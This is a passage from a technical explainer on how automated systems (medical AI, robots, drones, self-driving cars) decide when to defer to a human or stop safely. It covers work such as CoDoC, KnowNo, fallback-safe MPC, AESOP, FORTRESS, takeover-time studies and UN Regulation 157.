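The bracket equals 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise, so training raises the probability of deferring only on cases that the human got right. For a given kind of input, the expected loss is lowest when the output for each class is proportional to the probability of that class and the output for D is proportional, by the same factor, to the probability that the human is right.

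Suppose two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the human is right 90% of the time. Dividing each of these three numbers by their sum, 1.9, gives outputs of 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47, and the system defers because the third output is the largest. If the human is right only half of the time, the outputs are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the system answers. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the best deferral rule given enough data and a flexible enough model.

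A system that decides when to hand over to a human can use differences in what the model and the human do well. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis. Combining them reduced the number of cases that needed a radiologist by 74–92%.

### CoDoC

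Google DeepMind (2023) and Google Research developed CoDoC, which adds deferral to an existing diagnostic model. CoDoC is trained on the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the patient's true condition for each past case, and doesn't need the images. It learns for which scores clinicians were more reliable than the model, and sends new cases with those scores to a clinician.

The main test compared CoDoC with double reading on archived mammograms from UK breast screening. In double reading, two people read each mammogram and an arbitrator settles disagreements. CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the five commercial models tested. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, a Google abstract,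 reports 11% fewer false positives for lung cancer with 93% less work. The gains persisted with clinicians whose decisions were not in the training data.

Google DeepMind describes these medical settings as hypothetical. The clinicians in the archives read cases in the ordinary way, but CoDoC would give them only the cases the model could not settle, and they might read those differently. CoDoC also relies only on the confidence score. If the model confidently misreads an image from an unfamiliar scanner, the case may never reach a clinician.

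Prospective evidence, gathered as patients are screened, comes from using AI as an extra reader. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) added a commercial system to live breast screening on top of standard double reading. Humans still read every case, so the study doesn't establish that deferral is safe. A UK trial called EDITH will compare several AI tools across 30 sites, according to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*.

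A human reviewer can also overrule a correct decision by the model. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* describes a simulated review in which the arbitrators filtered out false positives but occasionally overruled the AI's detections. If an overruled detection was a real cancer, asking a human caused it to be missed.

### When the human's skill drops too

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs sends the human an unusual selection of cases. Suppose the human errs on 2% of familiar inputs, which make up 95% of the total, and on 22% of unfamiliar ones, for an average of 3%. With the costs from the original example, asking about an unfamiliar input costs 2 + 22 = 24, while stopping costs 8. A designer who used the 3% average would have put the cost of asking at 5 and wrongly chosen to ask about unfamiliar inputs instead of stopping.

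The system should stop instead of asking if the human's error rate is above the break-even point of 6%. If it can't stop safely, it should act on its own unless its error probability exceeds 24%. Accepting a one-in-five chance of error in an unfamiliar situation is uncomfortable, but the human would do no better.

Learning to defer can account for this only if the training data include human decisions on similar cases. A new kind of input has no such decisions, so the network's "defer" output is as unreliable as its other outputs. Before relying on asking humans, developers can test how well they handle cases chosen to be unusual. They can also keep a separate novelty check that triggers a stop.

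### KnowNo

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions often have to ask because the instruction is unclear. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal, a wrong guess could start a fire. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a planner called KnowNo for such cases. It works as follows:

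1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score. Scoring the letters avoids a bias in scoring whole sentences, whose probability depends heavily on their length.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold, set by conformal prediction from 400 example scenarios.
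4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human to choose among the remaining options, and the human halts the robot if none of them is right.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.50 and the metal one 0.35, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one is meant. If the instruction mentions plastic and the scores become 0.90 and 0.04, only the plastic bowl is above it, so the robot acts.

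If the human answers correctly, the plan can be wrong only if the set leaves out the right option. Calibration keeps the probability of this below a limit ε that the user chooses. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest score the right option receives at any step, so the limit covers the whole task.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, and the other worked in an office kitchen. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. They adjusted that level in simulation so that both methods planned equally well.

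| Task | Method | Plan correct | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | No questions | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No questions | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo met its targets of 75% correct plans for sorting and 85% in the kitchen, and it asked fewer questions than Simple Set. But it still asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting attempts. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so everyday instructions might need fewer questions. In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it had correct plans for, because the guarantee doesn't cover whether it sees and grasps objects correctly.

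The guarantee holds for any language model, but using a worse model results in more requests for help. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain letters regardless of the options, plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the share of tasks that needed help rose to 86%.

KnowNo's limit on errors, like any conformal guarantee of this kind, holds only in scenarios similar to those used to calibrate it. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the model may give a wrong option a score of 0.95, and the robot then acts without asking. The robot also asks as often as necessary to reach the success rate the user chose, even when the interruption is worse than a mistake would be.

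### Successors to KnowNo

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, retrain the language model so that more of its sets contain a single action. They add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

penalty = max(0, p_rival − δ), if the correct action's score is at least δ

Here δ is the threshold and p_rival is the highest score among the wrong actions. If δ is 0.2, the correct action scores 0.6 and p_rival is 0.3, the penalty is 0.1, and training pushes p_rival below the threshold. If the correct action isn't in the set, there is no penalty, and the ordinary loss first trains the model to include it. The threshold depends on the model's scores, so Wang and colleagues recompute it at intervals during training.

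They report that the planner asked fewer questions than with ordinary fine-tuning or an earlier conformal method, and that it also coped with real-robot tasks unlike those used for fine-tuning and calibration. The evidence for such tasks is experimental, since the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the decision to movements rather than plans. Because a slightly uncertain movement can lead to a failure much later, the method tests each threshold for asking on complete attempts at a task and measures whether they succeed, instead of calibrating the uncertainty of single actions.

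### Asking to avoid irreversible mistakes

A system can also store a human's answers and reuse them on similar inputs, so it needs to ask less often over time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines whether a system can learn this way when some mistakes are irreparable. Most learning theory assumes that a system can try every action and recover from the bad ones, but training a surgical robot that way would be unsafe.

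In their model, the system receives one input at each of T steps. It either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the system never observes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of getting through all T steps, and the system's regret is its shortfall compared with the mentor:

regret = Π μ(mentor's actions) − Π μ(system's actions)

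Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as T grows. In ordinary learning theory, only the average regret per step has to approach zero, which would allow a car to crash once and then drive well for years. Plaut and colleagues also want the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero.

The main assumption, called local generalization, is that the mentor's advice carries over to similar inputs. If the system copies what the mentor did for input x′ when it faces input *x*, the loss in safety is limited by the distance between the two:

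| μ(x, mentor's action for x) − μ(x, mentor's action for x′) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

With L = 1 and a distance of 0.001, copying the old answer adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk at that step.

Plaut and colleagues prove that even under this assumption, without further limits on the mentor's behaviour, any system whose share of questions shrinks to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections. Each section has its own right action, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. A wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe in the middle, or 1 in 40,000 on average. A system that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps must guess in at least 90% of the sections. It then acts wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance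 of avoiding catastrophe is around e^(−11), or 1 in 60,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor follows a fixed rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, without catastrophes. Their algorithm learns a rule from the mentor's answers and uses it to propose an action. It then finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that action. If that input is too far away, the system asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts. The learned rule keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. That check is a nearest-neighbour detector, and they suggest that other OOD scores could take its place.

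Under these assumptions, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question approach zero. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it offers little assurance if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no nearly safe mentor exists for it.

### How the number of questions grows

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to systems that must also do their task well, in an environment where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the system after a mistake. They also lowered the bound on questions. If *n* numbers describe each input, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to

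T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The exponent in the 2024 bound was (4n+1)/(4n+2), which is closer to 1. In exchange, the new bound on the risk of catastrophe shrinks slightly more slowly. The table shows the new bound as a share of all steps, with the constant factors set to 1, so the values illustrate the growth and are not predictions.

| Numbers describing each input | Share of steps with a question, T = 1 million | T = 1 billion |
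|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With ten numbers per input, halving how often the system asks a question takes about four million times as many steps. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the bound allows a question at almost every step. Real images may vary in far fewer ways, in which case a practical system could ask much less often. But the theorem shows only that a system can eventually become self-sufficient, which may take longer than any machine operates.

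### Agents that ask too late

Experiments with game-playing agents have tested the harder problem of noticing that an input is unfamiliar. In CoinRun, a video game, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it. Some agents still moved competently but ran past the coin to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. This happened less often when more of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

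In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help and compared several ways of deciding when to ask. Asking for help improved results consistently, but agents that used their internal state to decide asked only after they had already made a mistake. Trinh and Nguyen investigated why and found evidence that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. During training, the agents could always reach the coin by running right.

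This undermines the distance check that Plaut and colleagues rely on. The agent's own features can be almost identical for a familiar level and one with the coin in a new place, even though the right action is different. The network that couldn't tell dogs from cats had the same problem. A distance computed from the screen image, or from features trained on a wider range of tasks, might reflect the change.

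*YRC-Bench* (2025) tests more broadly when an agent should yield control to an expert. It has 19 environments, including 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. Its standard methods include entropy, energy and the gap between the two most probable actions. The experts are also programs, so the tests are easy to repeat but leave out the delay and mistakes that come with asking a person.

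## Stopping safely

The risks of stopping depend on the machine and where it stops. A robot arm can usually freeze, so a failure detector for a robot policy can end the attempt. But an arm that has trapped someone's hand needs to release it, and an arm that cuts power to its motors may drop its load. A car that halts in a motorway lane can be hit from behind, and driverless taxis have blocked traffic by stopping. An airliner cannot stop in the air. A small drone can hover, but only until its battery runs low, and landing immediately might put it on a road.

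A safety system can also stop too readily. An emergency braking system should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simple sensor such as a laser cannot distinguish the two. They consider stopping for every object the laser senses too conservative, because the car would so often be unavailable.

### The minimal risk condition

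SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Either a person or the driving system can bring the vehicle to this state. At level 3, the system can rely on a person to take over and, if necessary, stop the car. At levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

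The standard doesn't prescribe one manoeuvre, because the best one depends on the fault and the surroundings. From mildest to most abrupt, the usual options are:

1. Slow down, leave a larger gap and continue.
2. End the trip early, for example by taking the next exit or returning to the depot.
3. Pull over onto the shoulder or into a parking space.
4. Brake gently to a stop in the current lane, with the hazard lights on.
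5. Brake as hard as possible.

The first option only provides more time, while the others stop the vehicle. The milder manoeuvres generally require more sensor information. To pull over, a car has to find the shoulder and check the lane beside it, perhaps with the same cameras that triggered the alarm. Braking in its lane requires much less information but leaves the car in traffic. A designer therefore has to know which sensors still work after each kind of alarm before choosing a manoeuvre for it.

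### The Simplex architecture

Many fallback designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software on a running system. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but cannot be proven safe with a simple, verifiable one that performs less well or only brings the system to rest. Switching logic lets the complex controller act as long as the simple one could still take over and keep the system safe.

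The last condition depends on the recoverable states. A state, such as a car's position and speed, is recoverable if the simple controller can start from it, avoid every unsafe state and reach a safe resting state. A state can be safe now but unrecoverable. For example, a car travelling at 90 km/h five metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

An alarm also takes time to have an effect. If *R* is the set of recoverable states and *d* is the delay between the hazard's appearance and the simple controller's first action, the system has to satisfy

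every state it could reach within the next *d* seconds lies in *R*

The alarm must therefore come before the system reaches the edge of *R*, and a slower detector needs a wider margin.

### A braking example

Suppose the simple controller brakes in a straight line with a constant deceleration *a*. At speed *v*, the car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so a state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least that far away. With a delay of *d* seconds, the distance needed becomes

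v·d + v²/(2a)

The table gives the outcome when an obstacle comes into view 80 metres ahead.

| Speed | Delay | Deceleration | Distance needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 75 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 90 km/h | 1.0 s | 5 m/s² | 87.5 m | Hits the obstacle at 31 km/h |
| 90 km/h | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² (slippery road) | 117 m | Hits the obstacle at 53 km/h |
| 45 km/h | 1.0 s | 5 m/s² | 28 m | Stops 52 m short |

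In the second row, the car is in a recoverable state when the obstacle appears, because braking alone takes 62.5 metres, but its state becomes unrecoverable during the delay. At this speed, a car would travel 15 to 22 metres during the average delay of Cai and Koutsoukos's rain detector.

In the third row, even an instant alarm would be too late because braking alone takes 104 metres, so the car should already have been driving more slowly. With a view of 80 metres and a delay of one second, the highest safe speed is about 85 km/h on the dry road and 69 km/h on the slippery one. A monitor's delay therefore limits how fast the system may go even when nothing is wrong.

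### A small robot that brakes too late

The same problem caused every collision in an experiment reported in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021). The experiment used a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot from the Duckietown teaching platform, controlled by a Raspberry Pi computer. It followed a lane towards a stationary obstacle 70 centimetres away, and an alarm from its detector set the wheel speeds to zero.

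The detector was a variational autoencoder trained on street scenes and then on images of the empty test track. Its encoder turns each image into a probability distribution over short codes. The score was how far this distribution was from the standard one used in training, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Computing the score required only the encoder, so the robot didn't have to reconstruct the image.

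The robot made ten runs with each of four obstacles and stopped in time in 35 of the 40 runs (87.5%). Before each of the five collisions, the camera captured an image that scored above the threshold, but the detector finished processing it too late. The last two checks before each collision took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds, longer than the median. Passing images and motor commands between programs took much less time. The operating system did not guarantee when a task would finish, and Yuhas and colleagues recommend one that does for safety-critical uses. An average running time would not have revealed the problem, because the collisions followed unusually slow checks.

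With only 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 73% to 96%, assuming the runs were independent. Every run also had an obstacle, so the experiment didn't measure how often the robot would stop on an empty track. About one in five ordinary images would exceed the threshold, and the detector made about seven checks per run. Random alarms at that rate would stop a robot within seven checks 79% of the time. However, 20 of the 35 successful stops came within 20 centimetres of the obstacle, which suggests that the obstacle did raise the score.

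Ordinary image-processing code steered the robot, so the experiment did not test whether the monitor could catch a neural network's mistakes. The result is better evidence about timing on cheap hardware than about how well such a monitor protects a learned controller.

### Keeping a fallback available

The Duckiebot could stop safely anywhere on its track, but a delivery drone that lands as soon as its monitor raises an alarm might come down in a tree or on a road. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore make the drone plan its fallback before it needs one. They criticise earlier designs for assuming that some fallback, such as handing control to a human, is always safe.

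Their method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several seconds of movement, carries out the first step and then plans again. Fallback-safe MPC adds a second plan, which has to reach a recovery set within the planning period. A recovery set is a group of states that the system can remain in safely without its perception network. For a drone, it could be every state in which the drone is on the ground with zero speed. If *x* is the current state, *w* is a disturbance such as wind, *f* gives the next state and π is the recovery policy, then

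f(x, π(y), w) is in the recovery set, for every *x* in the set and every allowed *w*

Here *y* is the information that remains reliable after the network fails, such as a motion sensor's reading. The whole fallback plan can rely only on this information, since the network's output may be arbitrarily wrong.

Suppose a drone flying beside a wood plans four seconds ahead. If its next step would leave it more than four seconds from any safe landing place, the controller has to choose another step. This makes ordinary flights somewhat slower or longer, but it keeps a safe landing place within reach if there is an alarm.

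Simplex-style safety filters usually require the system's true state, or at least a bound on the error in its estimate. When a network estimates the state from images, no such bound is available for unfamiliar inputs. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone set a limit on the estimation error that the ordinary controller can tolerate, and use conformal prediction to calibrate a detector that raises an alarm when the error exceeds it. A higher limit makes the ordinary controller more cautious, while a lower one triggers the fallback more often.

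Sinha and colleagues tested the method in a simulator in which an aircraft taxis along a runway. Its network was trained on images from clear mornings. In an example without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, the position estimates immediately got worse, and all 20 simulated aircraft left the runway. With the fallback, the researchers report a safety guarantee and few false alarms, using far fewer examples than it took to train the network. The guarantee covers a whole run instead of a single image. But calibration needs trial runs in the new conditions, including some in which the network fails, so the guarantee cannot cover hazards that were not sampled.

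### AESOP

A drone may have several fallbacks, and choosing the right one can require understanding the scene. A large language model can interpret the scene but may take seconds to reply. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, which detects anomalies and chooses a fallback in separate steps.

For the alarm, an object detector describes what the camera sees, such as "a drone on the red box". A small language model converts the description into an embedding *e*, and the system compares it with the embeddings eᵢ of earlier, uneventful observations:

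score = −maxᵢ (e · eᵢ) / (|e| |eᵢ|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If even the most similar stored observation is too different, the system raises an alarm and sends the description to a larger language model. That model either selects a fallback or classifies the object as harmless, in which case the flight can continue.

The controller must be able to reach any available recovery region while it waits. It plans a route to each one and requires all the routes to be identical for the first K seconds, the longest time it allows for the reply. In practice, the drone slows down after an alarm and stays within reach of several landing places.

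In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly, AESOP allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to reply and always reached the region it chose. The earlier fallback-safe planner, adapted to wait for the language model, succeeded in 23% of the flights. It kept recovery plans available but continued its ordinary flight while waiting, so the chosen region was often out of reach when the answer came. A planner that prepared nothing in advance succeeded in 15%.

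The 100% figure measures whether the drone could carry out the choice, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test on written scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. GPT-3.5, which the real drone used, did so in 82% and 28%.

The alarm also depends on an accurate description. In simulated driving scenes, the best embedding model was 94% accurate when Sinha and colleagues corrected the list of detected objects by hand, but at most 70% accurate with the object detector's own list. They attribute the difference largely to the detector's mistakes on the simulator's artificial-looking images, since it was trained on real ones.

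On the real drone, they set K to 4.3 seconds after timing 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and finding that 95% returned within that time. No reply was late in their flights, but about one query in 20 would be, and they don't say what the drone should do then. A simple solution would be to choose a default fallback in advance and carry it out when the time runs out.

### FORTRESS

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system designed to find fallback destinations that nobody has marked on a map. It does its slow reasoning before an alarm occurs. During ordinary operation, a vision-language model receives a phrase such as "empty, horizontal building roofs" and marks matching points in the camera image. Another model lists ways the surroundings could be dangerous, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

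The system compares the embedding of each danger with those of places known to be safe, and sets a distance threshold that nearly all the safe places exceed. A new place counts as dangerous if

threshold − distance to the danger > 0

Suppose the threshold for "worker injury" is a distance of 0.30. A ladder at 0.42 is acceptable, but "person on a ladder" at 0.25 is not, even though a person alone may be acceptable. After an alarm, a planner searches for a route that avoids every dangerous place and leads to one of the stored destinations. If it finds none, it tries the next destination.

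The table compares average times on the drones' own computers, including the time for queries to remote models.

| System | Step | When | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP | Detect objects and compute the embedding | Continuously | 0.05 s |
| AESOP | Update the flight plans | Continuously | 0.02 s |
| AESOP | GPT-3.5 chooses a fallback | After the alarm | 3.1 s |
| FORTRESS | Find possible landing places | In advance | 5.8 s |
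| FORTRESS | List possible dangers | In advance | 3.7–15.7 s |
| FORTRESS | Set the thresholds | In advance | 3.9–5.4 s |
| FORTRESS | Check whether places are safe | After the alarm | 0.01 s |
| FORTRESS | Plan a route | After the alarm | 1.3 s |

FORTRESS still needs about 1.3 seconds after the alarm, during which a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 13 metres. Its stored information can also go out of date, for example if people walk onto a roof that was empty when the model marked it. In simulation, the system repeatedly checked for new objects as it flew and replanned if necessary.

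FORTRESS found and carried out safe landings on buildings in more than 90% of simulated trials. In the rest, every roof had a hazard on it. A version of AESOP given the same landing sites flew close to hazards such as a fire engine or a rooftop party, because its planner avoided only collisions. Another method kept four metres away from every detected object and often found no route. In a demonstration on real hardware, a drone chose a roof garden over roofs with a fire, building work or parked vehicles, but the demonstration did not measure a success rate.

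The danger check was less consistent than the landing results suggest. On images from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, its balanced accuracy was 90% with one embedding model and 66% with another. The second model had done as well as any on the road scenes, so a developer couldn't have used those results to pick the better one. Asking OpenAI's o3-mini directly gave 87% on the robot's images but took more than three seconds, so the prepared check's main advantage there was speed.

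### Restarting after a stop

After a fallback brings the system to a safe place, a person or an automated system must decide when it may continue. Ganai and colleagues list several reasons for waiting there: an outside danger may pass, the sensors may need recalibration or repair, or a human may have to step in. The evidence needed before a restart depends on the reason for waiting.

A system that stopped because spray covered its camera could restart itself once the images returned to normal. However, a single normal frame would be weak evidence that the problem had passed, and a system that used the same threshold for stopping and restarting might switch back and forth as its out-of-distribution score hovered around that threshold. Designers can avoid this by setting a stricter condition for restarting. For example, a car might stop when its score exceeds 0.8 and continue only after the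 score has stayed below 0.5 for ten seconds. The car must also be able to stop again if the problem returns.

A car that stops and waits for its out-of-distribution score to drop will stay stopped if the cause is an odd object that remains in view. AESOP uses a language model to decide whether it is safe to continue in such cases. When the detector on the real drone flagged a keyboard lying on the ground, the drone slowed down, the model classified the object as harmless, and the drone landed as planned. If the model selects a fallback instead, the controller commits to it and keeps the vehicle in the recovery region.

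A rule for restarting a stopped system should require new evidence, such as a view from another angle, and not just a new answer from the model. Repeating the request until the model gives permission makes a wrong clearance more likely. If a model wrongly clears 11% of dangerous anomalies, as GPT-4 did, and its errors are independent, it has a 30% chance of clearing a dangerous one at least once in three requests.

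Sinha and colleagues suggest that AESOP could learn from the larger model's decisions, so that a harmless object wouldn't trigger a second query. This would save time, but one wrong clearance could then stop AESOP from flagging every similar object. Balachandran found a related problem in detectors that learn from their own decisions. Requiring a person to confirm each clearance before the system stores it would reduce the risk.

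Evidence of a faulty sensor should come from testing the sensor itself, because a detector that compares images with training data may accept a plausible but wrong image. A situation outside the operational design domain is a larger problem because the developer's safety argument may no longer hold. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers decide before deployment how to respond to alarms, including what to do immediately, how to assess the consequences and how to correct the cause. They also want the system to log evidence that it has violated its safety requirements. A remote operator might be able to clear one car to drive around a fallen tree, but if the log shows that the whole fleet misreads fallen trees, the people responsible for the safety case should decide whether the fleet keeps driving.

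## Handing control to a human

After an alarm, a person can help in one of three ways. A driver in the seat can take the wheel. A remote driver can steer and brake over a mobile network. In remote assistance, a distant person answers a question or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps control. A driver in a moving car may have only seconds to respond, while a car that has already stopped can wait for a remote answer if it isn't blocking anyone.

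### Taking the wheel

Some automated cars let the driver read or watch a film until the system requests a takeover. If such a car reaches roadworks it can't handle, the driver has to notice the alarm, look up at the road, understand what is wrong, move their hands and feet to the controls, and act. Researchers can time several of these steps separately, for example by recording when the driver looks at the road and when their hands reach the wheel. The usual measure is takeover time, which runs from the alarm, or from the hazard if there is no alarm, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

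Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The experiments reported an average takeover time for each condition tested, 520 in all. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The table shows how much the average changed when an experiment varied one condition.

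| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard or system limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without a task | +1.19 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| An alarm, compared with no alarm | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
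| Alarm with sound or vibration, compared with a visual alarm only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alarm come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time to do it, so the mean of 2.72 seconds is not the time a driver needs. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds to take over, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. The longest average, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

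The effect of practice suggests that drivers would take over more slowly in everyday use than in the experiments. Participants often took over several times within an hour or so, while the owner of a reliable car might do so once in several months. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator know that a crash can't hurt them.

### Slow drivers and unsteady control

A designer has to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time and its standard deviation, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times vary more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals could be much slower than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions come from these outliers.

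Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 1 driver in 50 would then take more than 7 seconds, and about 1 in 370 would take more than 10. A fleet that hands over control 10,000 times a year would have about 27 takeovers longer than 10 seconds, despite the short average.

Takeover time is also a poor measure of how well the person drives afterwards. A driver who brakes after two seconds without checking the mirror has a short takeover time but may still cause a crash. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found in a simulator that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. Another review cited by Zhang and colleagues, of 11 studies, concluded that drivers with more time take over later but better. It considered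 less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, while a separate review of 17 studies gave 10 seconds as an adequate limit.

### UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers passenger cars that keep themselves in lane without the driver's constant attention, also sets a minimum waiting time of ten seconds. It took effect in January 2021. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations.

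The regulation calls the request to take over a transition demand. The sequence is as follows:

1. The car issues the demand when it recognises that it can't continue, or early enough before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, to stop in time if the driver doesn't respond. Any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else switches off automatically.
2. The car keeps driving while it waits. It must intensify the warning within four seconds.
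3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.
4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until it comes to a standstill or the driver takes over.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². It therefore needs to drive itself for more than half a kilometre after the takeover demand.

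That is reasonable if the car knows in advance that its permitted road is about to end. It is harder to justify if an out-of-distribution detector raised the alarm, because the car must then steer for those ten seconds using the perception system that is in doubt. A designer could make the car treat the alarm as a severe failure and brake immediately, but then every false alarm would slow it in motorway traffic. A fallback that doesn't use the perception network, like the one Sinha and colleagues designed for drones, would make the ten seconds safer.

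### Rare alarms and false alarms

The takeover experiments mostly tested people who expected something to happen. People who watch for rare events do worse. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators had to search for submarines for hours at a time. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

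Rarity itself makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

A loud alarm should help because the driver doesn't have to keep watching for hazards. But if the detector misses a hazard, no alarm sounds, and the driver has to notice a rare event unprompted, as Mackworth's volunteers did. The driver is therefore a weak backup for the detector's misses, and is likely to be a weaker one the better the system normally drives.

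False alarms cause people to ignore true ones. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which people worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Around nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Someone who behaved this way with a monitor whose alarms are true 1 time in 530, as in the earlier example of rare inputs, would ignore almost all of them, including the true ones.

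Reducing false alarms makes each alarm more believable, but drivers get less practice because alarms are rarer. Drills can provide some of that practice. Airport X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons into pictures of real bags to keep screeners alert, and a car maker could have drivers practise takeovers on an easy stretch of road. The one-second improvement at the second takeover suggests that this would help, but it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

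### Remote drivers and remote assistants

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who remotely support their automated vehicles. The companies' replies and filings to California's transport regulator describe this work in unusual detail.

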